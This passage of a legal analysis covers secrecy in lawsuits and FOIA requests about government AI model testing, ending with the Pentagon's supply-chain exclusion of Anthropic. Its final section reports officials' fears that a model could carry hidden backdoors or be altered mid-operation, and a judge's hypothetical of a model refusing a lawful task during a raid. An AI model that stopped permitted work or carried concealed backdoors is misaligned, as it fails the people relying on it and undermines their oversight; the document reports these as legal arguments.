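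He also found a good deal wrong:

- Cases took much longer and cost more, especially in Northern Ireland.
- Far more claims settled than Parliament had expected, often after the special advocate had seen the evidence but before any of it reached the claimant. He wanted the advocates to attend settlement talks.
- The government had promised a searchable database of closed judgments, so that special advocates could find earlier rulings. It had stopped working by 2013. Judges set up a library instead, which no judge, special advocate or government lawyer had used.

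His verdict calls for some caution. The government asked him to examine how the Act worked, not whether Parliament should have passed it. Nobody can know how the settled cases would have ended without closed hearings. Since the settlements are confidential, it's hard to tell whether claimants accepted fair offers or gave up because they couldn't see the evidence against them.

### Canada lets judges weigh the secret

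Under section 38 of the *Canada Evidence Act* (1985), anyone who expects to reveal sensitive information in a case must notify the Attorney General. If the two disagree about disclosure, a specially designated Federal Court judge asks whether the information is relevant, whether disclosing it would harm international relations, national defence or national security, and, if so, whether the public interest still favours disclosure. Unlike a British judge under the 2013 Act, who normally doesn't ask the last question, a Canadian judge can find that disclosure would do harm and still order it, in whole or in part, or order a summary or a written admission of facts.

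The Attorney General can override a judge's disclosure order by issuing a renewable certificate that blocks disclosure for ten years. A single appeal judge can cancel the certificate, but only if the information is unrelated to national defence, national security or foreign sources.

Section 38 covers company disputes and even a company's own documents. Singh (2026), in *National security regime applies to litigant-generated information*, reported that the Federal Court applied it to material a private litigant had generated, in a $5 billion fraud case involving a former Saudi official. An AI developer that kept its own notes of a classified test could therefore need a judge's permission to use them. But judges sometimes allow disclosure. In a suit over a border bridge, the court released some of the government's documents to the bridge's owner, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada (Attorney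 General) v. Canadian Transit Company*.

Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held in *British Columbia Civil Liberties Association v. Attorney General of Canada* (Heckman, 2026) that the judge deciding a case can read secret evidence withheld from one of the parties. The association had complained in 2014 that Canada's security service was monitoring opponents of an oil pipeline. A watchdog rejected the complaint in a top-secret report, and the association asked the Federal Court to review that decision. The judge who handled the secrecy dispute lifted the redactions from six paragraphs that the association needed for its argument. She then gave the full record to the judge who would decide the case.

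The association relied on *Al Rawi* and argued that only clear words from Parliament could permit this. Heckman replied that the Act gives judges broad discretion, and that a judge needs the whole record even to tell whether the hearing can be fair. The judge can also appoint a friend of the court, an independent lawyer with clearance, to challenge the government's evidence. This answer is sensible, but the government's position had shifted. In May 2024, a Justice Department witness told a parliamentary committee that the Act "generally does not allow" courts to consider protected information when deciding a case.

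Parliament has since settled the question for most reviews of federal decisions with a procedure it added to the Act in 2024. One judge decides both what stays secret and who wins, and may rely on evidence the non-government party never sees. The judge must provide a summary that leaves that party "reasonably informed", but may also rely on information that no summary covers. Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers* explains that this is for points a summary doesn't specifically address. If the party still knows too little for a fair hearing, the judge can grant a remedy, which under the *Canada Evidence Act* can include deciding an issue, or even the whole case, against the government. American judges have a similar power in criminal trials, but American civil procedure has no general equivalent.

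The judge may also appoint a special counsel, whose job is much like that of a British special advocate. Justice Canada says the procedure can cover decisions about contracts and investments, but that a company may not need a special counsel when a matter is "purely commercial". A developer that challenged a federal contract decision might therefore have nobody to protect its interests in the closed hearing.

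### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who sees the secret | Risk of a leak | Fairness to the excluded side | Quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Judge, outside lawyers and experts | Moderate | Good, though lawyers can't consult their client about everything | High |
| Judge reads alone | Judge | Lowest of those that use the evidence | Poor | Depends on the judge spotting errors unaided |
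| Security-cleared lawyers | Judge and the party's own lawyers | Higher, and it grows with each person admitted | Fair to good | High if experts can help |
| Special advocate | Judge and an appointed lawyer | Low | Fair, better with a useful gist | Better than a judge alone |
| Summary or admission of facts | Judge sees the original, the party sees the substitute | Low if the wording is careful | Good if the substitute covers the disputed point | High on simple facts, lower on technical ones |
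| Exclusion under the state secrets privilege | Nobody at trial | Very low | Depends on who needed the evidence | Often no decision on the merits |

The accidental disclosures at the A-12 depositions support the worry about leaks. British judges have refused for similar reasons to admit the claimant's own lawyers under a promise of secrecy, an arrangement called a confidentiality ring. Ouseley adds that a ring would divide lawyers from their clients, who might press them to reveal the evidence, and that some lawyers would fail the vetting.

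Those reasons for preferring special advocates are good when the claimant is a suspected terrorist but weaker when it is a company whose staff already work on classified networks. The government has trusted some of these people with comparable secrets, so the extra risk from admitting one cleared lawyer seems small.

Having a judge read the secret evidence alone is inexpensive and secure, but the judge hears only one side. The Supreme Court of Canada said, in a passage that Justice Canada quotes, that a judge cannot make up for the lack of "informed scrutiny, challenge and counter-evidence" that someone familiar with the case could provide. The problem is worse with technical evidence, because a judge can usually tell whether an official's account of a meeting makes sense but may not notice that a test was scored with the wrong answer key.

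### The State Secrets Protection Act

Some members of Congress have tried to give American civil judges more of these tools. Representative Jerrold Nadler and several Democratic colleagues introduced the State Secrets Protection Act, H.R. 5956, in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *State Secrets Protection Act Introduced in House* explains that a court would have had to assess a claim of privilege independently instead of simply deferring to officials. If the claim was valid, the court would have had to consider whether an unprivileged substitute could replace the secret evidence.

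The first of these would have given judges a larger role than *Reynolds* does. The second would have applied the idea behind CIPA to civil cases. It would probably have saved some suits in which a few facts are secret, such as a date or a location, and helped less in suits like *Jeppesen*, where secrecy affected the whole dispute.

The bill expired with that Congress, as other versions did before and after it. No successor appears to be pending, so American judges still rely mainly on court-made rules.

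### Which methods suit a classified model test?

Suppose CAISI gives an unreleased model 200 classified questions about cyberattacks and marks 126 of its answers correct. Officials treat a score of 120 or more as dangerous and delay the release. The developer says that ten of those answers were wrong, which would lower the score to 116.

To settle this, the court needs to know how many answers CAISI graded incorrectly, which it can learn without publishing the questions. An independent expert with clearance could regrade the disputed answers and report the corrected score. If the threshold is itself secret, as the one under Executive Order 14409 reportedly is, the expert could report only whether the model is still above it. The government's lawyers and a cleared lawyer for the developer could question the expert in a closed hearing.

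An outside expert is better here than one of the developer's engineers, because even an engineer with clearance might later train a model on the questions. The engineers could still explain in advance, without seeing the questions, how their model formats answers and where automatic marking tends to go wrong.

Ordinary protective orders would cover the model's design and any weaknesses that are only commercially sensitive. A summary would be enough for simple facts, such as whether CAISI ran the test once or several times. It would not be enough for the marking dispute, where the mistake may be in one word of an answer.

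Different courts would be able to do more or less of this:

- **In Britain**, a special advocate could call the expert in the closed hearing. The difficulty would be getting the court's permission to ask the developer follow-up questions once the advocate had read the test.
- **In Canada**, the judge could appoint a special counsel, and if the developer still knew too little to argue its case, could decide the marking dispute in its favour.
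- An American judge could appoint the expert but couldn't grant the clearance, and the government could claim the state secrets privilege instead. If the dispute arose from a supply-chain exclusion, section 1327 would seem to prevent the developer's side from seeing the test material at all, even through a cleared expert.

A developer can improve its position by negotiating the procedure into its testing agreement before any dispute arises. The agreement could name a cleared expert acceptable to both sides, say what that person may report, and require CAISI to keep the original answers. The government might still claim the privilege if the case reached court. But the two sides could settle a marking dispute through the expert without going to court, and neither would have to reveal more than it had agreed to.

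## Can the public sue to see the agreements?

Yes, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency and sue in federal district court if the agency refuses. Getting readable records is harder. By early November 2026, the most direct attempt so far, a suit over the government's rules for reviewing AI models before release, had produced 132 almost entirely blank pages and a list of 30 records that officials withheld in full.

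Judges can review secrecy claims more closely under FOIA than under the state secrets privilege. The agency must prove that one of the Act's nine exemptions covers the record. The judge decides the question afresh and may read the record in private, even if it is classified. The Supreme Court held in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) that judges could not question a record's classification, but Congress amended the Act the next year, over President Ford's veto, to let them do so. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate. Since 2016, it may withhold exempt material only if it can foresee some harm from disclosure or another law forbids release. Requesters can't easily argue about pages they haven't seen, so courts make agencies produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it.

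The Act covers the Pentagon and CAISI. It does not cover Congress or the President's personal staff.

### The suit over the review framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit whose stated mission is to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, sent the same request to four bodies on 7 August 2026: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury. It asked about two programmes, the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. For each, it wanted the text or terms, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority. In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it was not seeking classified information, including the classified benchmarks and the threshold for coverage.

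ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked for the request to be delivered another way. The other two did not reply within the ten days that FOIA allows for deciding whether to hurry a request. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, or an index of what they withheld, by 30 September.

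That is very fast for a FOIA case. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ refuses to release Qatari jet memo* describes a more typical wait. The Justice Department agreed to expedite a request for one legal memo, estimated that it would need 620 days, and denied the request almost 18 months after receiving it. But courts in Washington sometimes set early deadlines when records would soon be useless. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites orders to release records before the 2020 census closed and during congressional hearings on warrantless wiretapping.

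The comparison fits GOLD EAGLE well, because Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew the legal protections for companies that share information through it. It fits the review framework less well. Protect Democracy conceded that the urgency there did not depend on a single date, and argued instead that the government reviews every new model under rules that outsiders can't check. A judge could accept that argument, but most of the earlier orders the group cited were issued ahead of a vote, a hearing or some other fixed event.

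The science office released its 132 pages about two weeks after the suit. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, posted images of them on his newsletter in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He found almost nothing to read except the names of two officials in the correspondence, the head of the science office and the government's chief technology officer. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged Trump on 9 September to release the framework, while accepting that some portions might have to stay secret.

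In a report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD withheld them despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The table is based on the description of the letter and index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny.

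| Protect Democracy asked for | ONCD listed | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the review framework | A seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Terms of GOLD EAGLE given to AI companies | Nothing described in this way | None |
| Documents that identify the "trusted partners" with early access | 28 records, 46 pages, nearly all emails to AI labs, dated 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |
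| The legal authority for both programmes | A seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May | 5 |

The list shows that the first email to a lab about trusted partners went out five weeks before officials finished the framework, so the government was clearing particular customers for early access while the rules for choosing them were still in draft. The only record the government offered on legal authority is a draft of the order that Trump signed nine days later, well before GOLD EAGLE existed. Perhaps nobody wrote a fuller legal analysis, or the search missed it. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to decide whether the search was adequate, both for legal analysis and for the missing GOLD EAGLE terms.

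Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Is the framework classified?

FOIA's Exemption 1 covers national security information that officials have classified under an executive order. A classification marking alone isn't enough. The D.C. Circuit (2025) said in another FOIA case that the information must meet the substantive criteria of Executive Order 13526 and that officials must have classified it properly under that order.

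There are good reasons to doubt that the framework is classified. Trump's June order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. When reporters asked about the framework on 3 August, a White House official seemed to treat it as unclassified, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House was "going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

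Under Executive Order 13526, people may normally see classified information only if they have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. No public account establishes whether the company staff met those conditions. Axios reported that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final document. Officials would handle a classified document that way, but also an unclassified one they wanted to keep out of the news.

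The government can answer some of this. The anonymous official may have been wrong, and a few sentences of the framework may repeat the classified threshold. Officials may also have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the decision. The judge should therefore ask who classified the framework and when. Officials had to follow that procedure if they classified it after 7 August, and the White House misdescribed its own document if they classified it before 3 August.

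ONCD warned in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the executive order's three classification levels, which are defined by "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage".

Judges give substantial weight to a sworn explanation from a responsible official, and they seldom order the release of records withheld under Exemption 1. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit allowed the US Trade Representative to withhold a paper on investment rules that American negotiators had already given to more than 30 other governments. A trial judge had ordered its release, but the appeals court accepted the officials' prediction that publication would limit their room to negotiate. So showing a document to outsiders does not by itself defeat a claim of classification.

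That precedent is the government's best one, though it doesn't fit perfectly. The harm in the trade case came from revealing a negotiating position, whereas the framework tells companies how to submit a model and what protections apply. Trump's order had also already published the outline, including the 30 days of access and the topics the framework must cover. A judge who read all seven pages would probably find sentences that are safe to release. Protect Democracy's own complaint may cause it a problem, because it disclaimed classified information and the government can argue that it therefore has no basis to challenge the withholding of such information.

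### Statutes that require secrecy

Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. An indicator might describe an attack or a flaw that an attacker could use. If a power company told GOLD EAGLE about a flaw in its control software, the statute would keep that report secret.

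The statute doesn't seem to cover the framework, because officials wrote it and showed it to companies rather than receiving it from them. A list of customers with early access to a model doesn't describe an attack or a defence either. ONCD may offer a better explanation, perhaps for particular passages, when it has to justify the claim to a judge.

Agencies often claim Exemptions 1 and 3 together, and for intelligence records the two can raise almost the same question. The Justice Department (2025) summarised a September 2025 ruling in which the judge asked, under both exemptions, whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. When the Exemption 3 claim rests on the cybersecurity statute, a court must decide the two exemptions separately, because a framework could be properly classified and still contain no threat indicator.

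A different statute would matter for a request to CAISI. Under a CRADA, the type of agreement Congress created for joint research, a federal laboratory may not disclose the company's trade secrets. Its director may also withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. If CAISI measured a model's skill at cyberattacks under such an agreement on 1 June 2026, it could withhold a qualifying score until June 2031, when the model would probably be long out of use.

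This protection covers research results, so an agreement's text isn't exempt merely because the agreement is a CRADA. If CAISI's 2026 testing agreements are not CRADAs, the five-year rule doesn't apply, and CAISI would find it harder to withhold a score as commercial information because its own staff produced the score. A developer that cares about secrecy therefore has a reason to ask for a CRADA, besides the better chance of damages if the government breaks the agreement.

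### Commercial secrets after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. For decades, courts usually asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had ordered disclosure because the expected harm to the stores was too small to meet the test.

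The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Under that reading, information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. He left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would also have required companies to show that disclosure would cause genuine harm. The 2016 requirement of foreseeable harm restores part of the inquiry into harm, and trial judges have disagreed about how much.

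An AI developer can easily meet Gorsuch's test for a model's internal files, training methods or unfixed weaknesses. The list of trusted partners is less simple. ONCD justifies withholding it by saying that the names derive from confidential customer lists that labs submitted. If a lab proposed 55 customers and officials approved 40, ONCD could plausibly withhold the 55 names because they came from the lab. But officials themselves produced the number 40, any reasons for rejecting the other 15, and the names of any partners they added, such as a foreign government.

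The same distinction applies to the agreements. If both sides negotiated a term, it isn't obvious that the government "obtained" it from the company. Courts still protect some contract figures. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit let the Air Force withhold detailed prices from an engine maintenance contract, so the Pentagon might withhold prices if someone requested its eight classified-network agreements. A limit on domestic surveillance would be hard to defend as a commercial secret, and OpenAI could hardly claim that clauses on its own website are confidential. The Pentagon would have a stronger case for withholding the rest as classified.

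Some requesters are already seeking contracts of this sort. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued several agencies for records on the influence of private corporations, including the data-analysis company Palantir, over government data. According to Law & Crime's *Trump admin violating FOIA by refusing to release documents about Palantir*, the group wants complete copies of every contract and memorandum of understanding between those agencies and Palantir. Only the tax service had responded, with 619 pages. In September 2026, Democracy Defenders Fund announced a suit on behalf of a news organisation that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI (*DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*, 2026).

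### Can a document be internal after companies have seen it?

Exemption 5 covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that a party suing the agency could not normally obtain. It protects advice given before a decision, and two Supreme Court rulings limit how broadly agencies can apply it.

In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears asked for memos in which the National Labor Relations Board's top lawyer told regional offices whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Supreme Court ordered disclosure of memos that told an office to drop a case, treating them as final decisions because they ended the matter. Memos that told an office to go ahead could stay secret because the Board would still have to decide those cases. The Court reasoned that the public has little need to see discarded arguments but a strong interest in the law an agency applies.

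On that reasoning, the framework looks final. It is dated 31 July, the official who spoke to Axios on 3 August called it complete, and companies then saw what Axios described as the final copy. But the White House says it is still working with industry on implementation. How officials use the framework probably matters more than whether they call it final. The D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that the Energy Department could not keep a body of "secret law" for its dealings with the public just by declining to call it final. If officials are applying the seven-page framework to new models, they have a weak claim that it is only advice.

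The second limit comes from *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). Indian tribes had sent the department their views on how to divide scarce water in Oregon and California, and an association of irrigators asked to see the correspondence. The department compared the tribes to outside consultants, whose advice some courts treat as internal. Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the tribes' letters were not internal, because consultants don't represent their own interests when they advise an agency, whereas the tribes were competing with others for the water.

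AI labs that return edits on a draft resemble the tribes in Klamath. They want lighter obligations and a say over which customers get a model first, which may hurt companies outside the process. Exemption 5 therefore should not protect the labs' edits from a request by Protect Democracy or anyone else, although Exemption 4 might protect particular details.

ONCD also claimed the presidential communications privilege, an argument that avoids *Sears*. This privilege protects confidential communications involving the President or his close advisers and, unlike the deliberative process privilege, also covers final documents. Agencies have used it broadly. In the *Council on American-Islamic Relations* litigation in Connecticut, the Department of Homeland Security relied on it to withhold an entire report required by a 2017 executive order.

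Unlike that report, which went to the President, the framework went to companies. A closer case is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), in which Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered the release of President Obama's unclassified directive on development aid. She thought the White House had circulated the directive too widely within the government to claim it was a confidential communication. Officials controlled the framework much more tightly, banning photographs, but they showed it to people outside the government.

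The draft executive order fits Exemption 5 much better. It preceded the decision, it includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, and the signed version is public. Protect Democracy will probably not get the draft. Its best chance is with the framework, where the outcome will likely depend on the claim of classification.

### When an agency won't admit that an agreement exists

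ONCD listed what it was withholding, but an agency can sometimes refuse to say whether it has any records at all. This is called a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems. Newspapers soon reported that the company was working with the NSA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) then asked the NSA for any cybersecurity agreement with Google and for its communications with the company about Gmail. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had such records, relying on Exemption 3 and a 1959 statute that protects information about its functions and activities.

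In *EPIC v. NSA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit upheld the NSA's refusal to confirm or deny a relationship with Google and did not make the agency search its files first. Part of the NSA's job was to protect government computers, and government staff used Google's products. Either answer could let attackers work out whether the agency regarded a weakness in those products as a threat. EPIC objected that an unsolicited message from Google would reveal nothing about the NSA, but the judges answered that its existence would still be evidence of dealings between the two.

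CAISI cannot refuse to confirm or deny that its testing agreements exist, because it announced them. The NSA could give that answer, known as a Glomar response, about an agreement it has never acknowledged. OpenAI has said that intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before they could use the system it supplies to the Pentagon. Anyone who asked the NSA whether it has since signed one should expect a Glomar response, even if many newspapers had reported the deal.

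Official public statements can defeat an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it has records. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit rejected such a refusal by the CIA about drone strikes, because the President, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all discussed the subject in public. The ruling only forced the CIA to admit that it had records, and the agency could still claim exemptions for each of them.

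### Vaccine contracts in the European Union

European Union law gives citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by EU institutions. An institution may refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Neither Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act nor the EU's own exceptions for security and international relations include this public-interest test.

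The leading rulings concern Covid vaccines. Margrete Auken and other Green members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission for its purchase contracts with pharmaceutical companies and received heavily redacted copies. In *Auken and Others v Commission* (2024), the EU's General Court annulled part of that decision. The court found that the Commission had not shown how fuller access to the clauses on compensating the companies for liability would harm the companies' commercial interests. The Commission had also blacked out the names in the negotiators' conflict-of-interest declarations, although the applicants had explained why the public needed them to check for conflicts. The court upheld other redactions, and the Commission appealed.

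The EU judges expected the Commission to explain what specific and foreseeable harm each redaction would prevent. Under *Argus Leader*, an American agency can start from the fact that the company usually keeps the information private, so it has somewhat less to explain. In an AI agreement, the European approach would help requesters most with clauses about who pays when a model causes damage, which are close to the clauses in *Auken*, and less with technical details of the model.

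The court's other ruling, *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission* (2025), concerned texts that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged with Pfizer's chief executive during the vaccine negotiations. Matina Stevi, a *New York Times* journalist, asked for the texts, and the Commission replied that it did not hold any. Such a statement is normally presumed to be true, but the General Court found the presumption rebutted because both people had told the newspaper about their contacts. The Commission then had to explain credibly where it had searched and what had happened to the messages, and it had not done so. Protect Democracy would be in a similar position to Stevi's if a company confirmed that it had received written terms for GOLD EAGLE.

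The remedy in Europe is weaker, however. When the General Court annuls a refusal, the institution decides again, so Stevi won without getting the messages. An American judge can order an agency to hand over a record, but cannot order it to produce one it no longer has.

### British law on contracts and security bodies

In Britain, a person whose request for a document is refused under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. Officials can withhold information if its release would harm commercial interests or national security, but in both cases they must weigh the public interest in disclosure. They do not have to do this for information given to them in confidence if the person who gave it could sue for breach of confidence over its release.

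That last exemption does not normally cover a contract. Derry City Council, in Northern Ireland, ran an airport and refused to reveal its agreement with the airline Ryanair. In 2006, the tribunal ordered disclosure, holding that the council had not "obtained" the terms from Ryanair because the two had agreed them together. British law is therefore clearer than American law that a developer can't make an agreement secret just by treating the negotiated terms as its own confidential information. The exemption would still cover the developer's test results and technical files.

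No published decision of the Commissioner or the tribunal appears to deal with an agreement between the AI Security Institute and a developer. The closest dispute concerned the 2023 data-platform contract between the NHS in England and Palantir. The NHS published the contract with most of the pages blacked out and then faced a legal challenge from campaigners. A request for one of the Institute's agreements would start from a stronger legal position than a request to an intelligence agency, because the Institute is part of an ordinary government department.

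The request could still fail because British law gives absolute protection to information that comes from, or relates to, the security bodies it lists, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Courts do not weigh this protection against the public interest. The Institute is not on the list, but the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. If the Centre helped to test a model, the department could withhold the Centre's contribution without showing any harm, and could refuse to say whether the Centre had been involved.

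## How closely did courts review the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic?

In March 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two lawsuits. In August a district judge in San Francisco examined the Pentagon's evidence in detail and ruled for Anthropic on one statute. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one, after asking mainly whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. The lawsuits have put more of the government's dealings with an AI developer on the public record than FOIA requests have so far.

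### How far judges defer on national security

The Navy refused Thomas Egan a security clearance because of his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and he lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not review whether the refusal was justified. Justice Blackmun reasoned that the agency that protects secrets should predict who might betray them. He added that courts are reluctant to intervene in military matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

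Congress lets suppliers challenge an exclusion in court, so *Egan* doesn't stop their lawsuits, though it gives government lawyers an argument for light review. *Egan* also leaves constitutional claims open, such as those the Court let a former CIA employee bring later in 1988.

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted military airspace. President Obama ordered the company to sell them in 2012, and it never learned why. Although Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) that the company still had a constitutional right to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to reply. The government did not have to disclose the classified evidence. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that opinion, later sat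 on Anthropic's case.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, and the justices decided the case without it. They still gave "substantial respect" to the government's prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data. A court can therefore defer heavily to the government without relying on its secret evidence.

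### The quarrel over two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the Northern District of California, sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

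Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that these two limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the policy by technical means.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei said that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes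 possible. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

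The next afternoon, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company and that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determinations followed on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

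### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that use the same term, "supply chain risk". Each requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress required challenges under the newer statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where the judges may read secret records that the supplier can't see. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and it filed both suits on 9 March.

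| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
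| Under review | The formal designation and the posts by Trump and Hegseth | The formal exclusion |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Left the exclusion in force, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

The early rulings differed. In April the D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the exclusion while Anthropic's case went ahead, but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk" of financial loss to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

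### The department's reasons

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He described Claude as a "black box" whose maker could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation, or hide biases and backdoors in it. He also argued that the risk had grown in stages, saying that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had asked for a role in approving operations, and had then become "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued and had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

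Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a company that supplies the department's software. Neither court named the operation when describing that incident. Anthropic had filed press reports identifying it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState.

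Government lawyers also argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of products the department buys from other companies, and that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. They said judges should defer most when officials predict a security risk, because such predictions are part of the officials' expertise.

Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In a hypothetical case, a unit uses Claude to sort intercepted messages during a raid, and the model stops because some of the senders appear to be American. The law might allow the search, but the unit would have lost the tool when it needed it most.

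Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a more moderate case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

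### Can an open refusal be a supply-chain risk?

Judge Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or publicly insisting on a contract term. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. If the Secretary could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust, she wrote, the necessity requirement would mean little.

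In the D.C. Circuit's opinion in Anthropic's case, Katsas interpreted a differently worded statute. Section 4713 applies to "any person", so the supplier itself can be the source of the risk. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things. On his reading, training Claude to refuse some tasks manipulates its design and affects how it functions, which made manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk.

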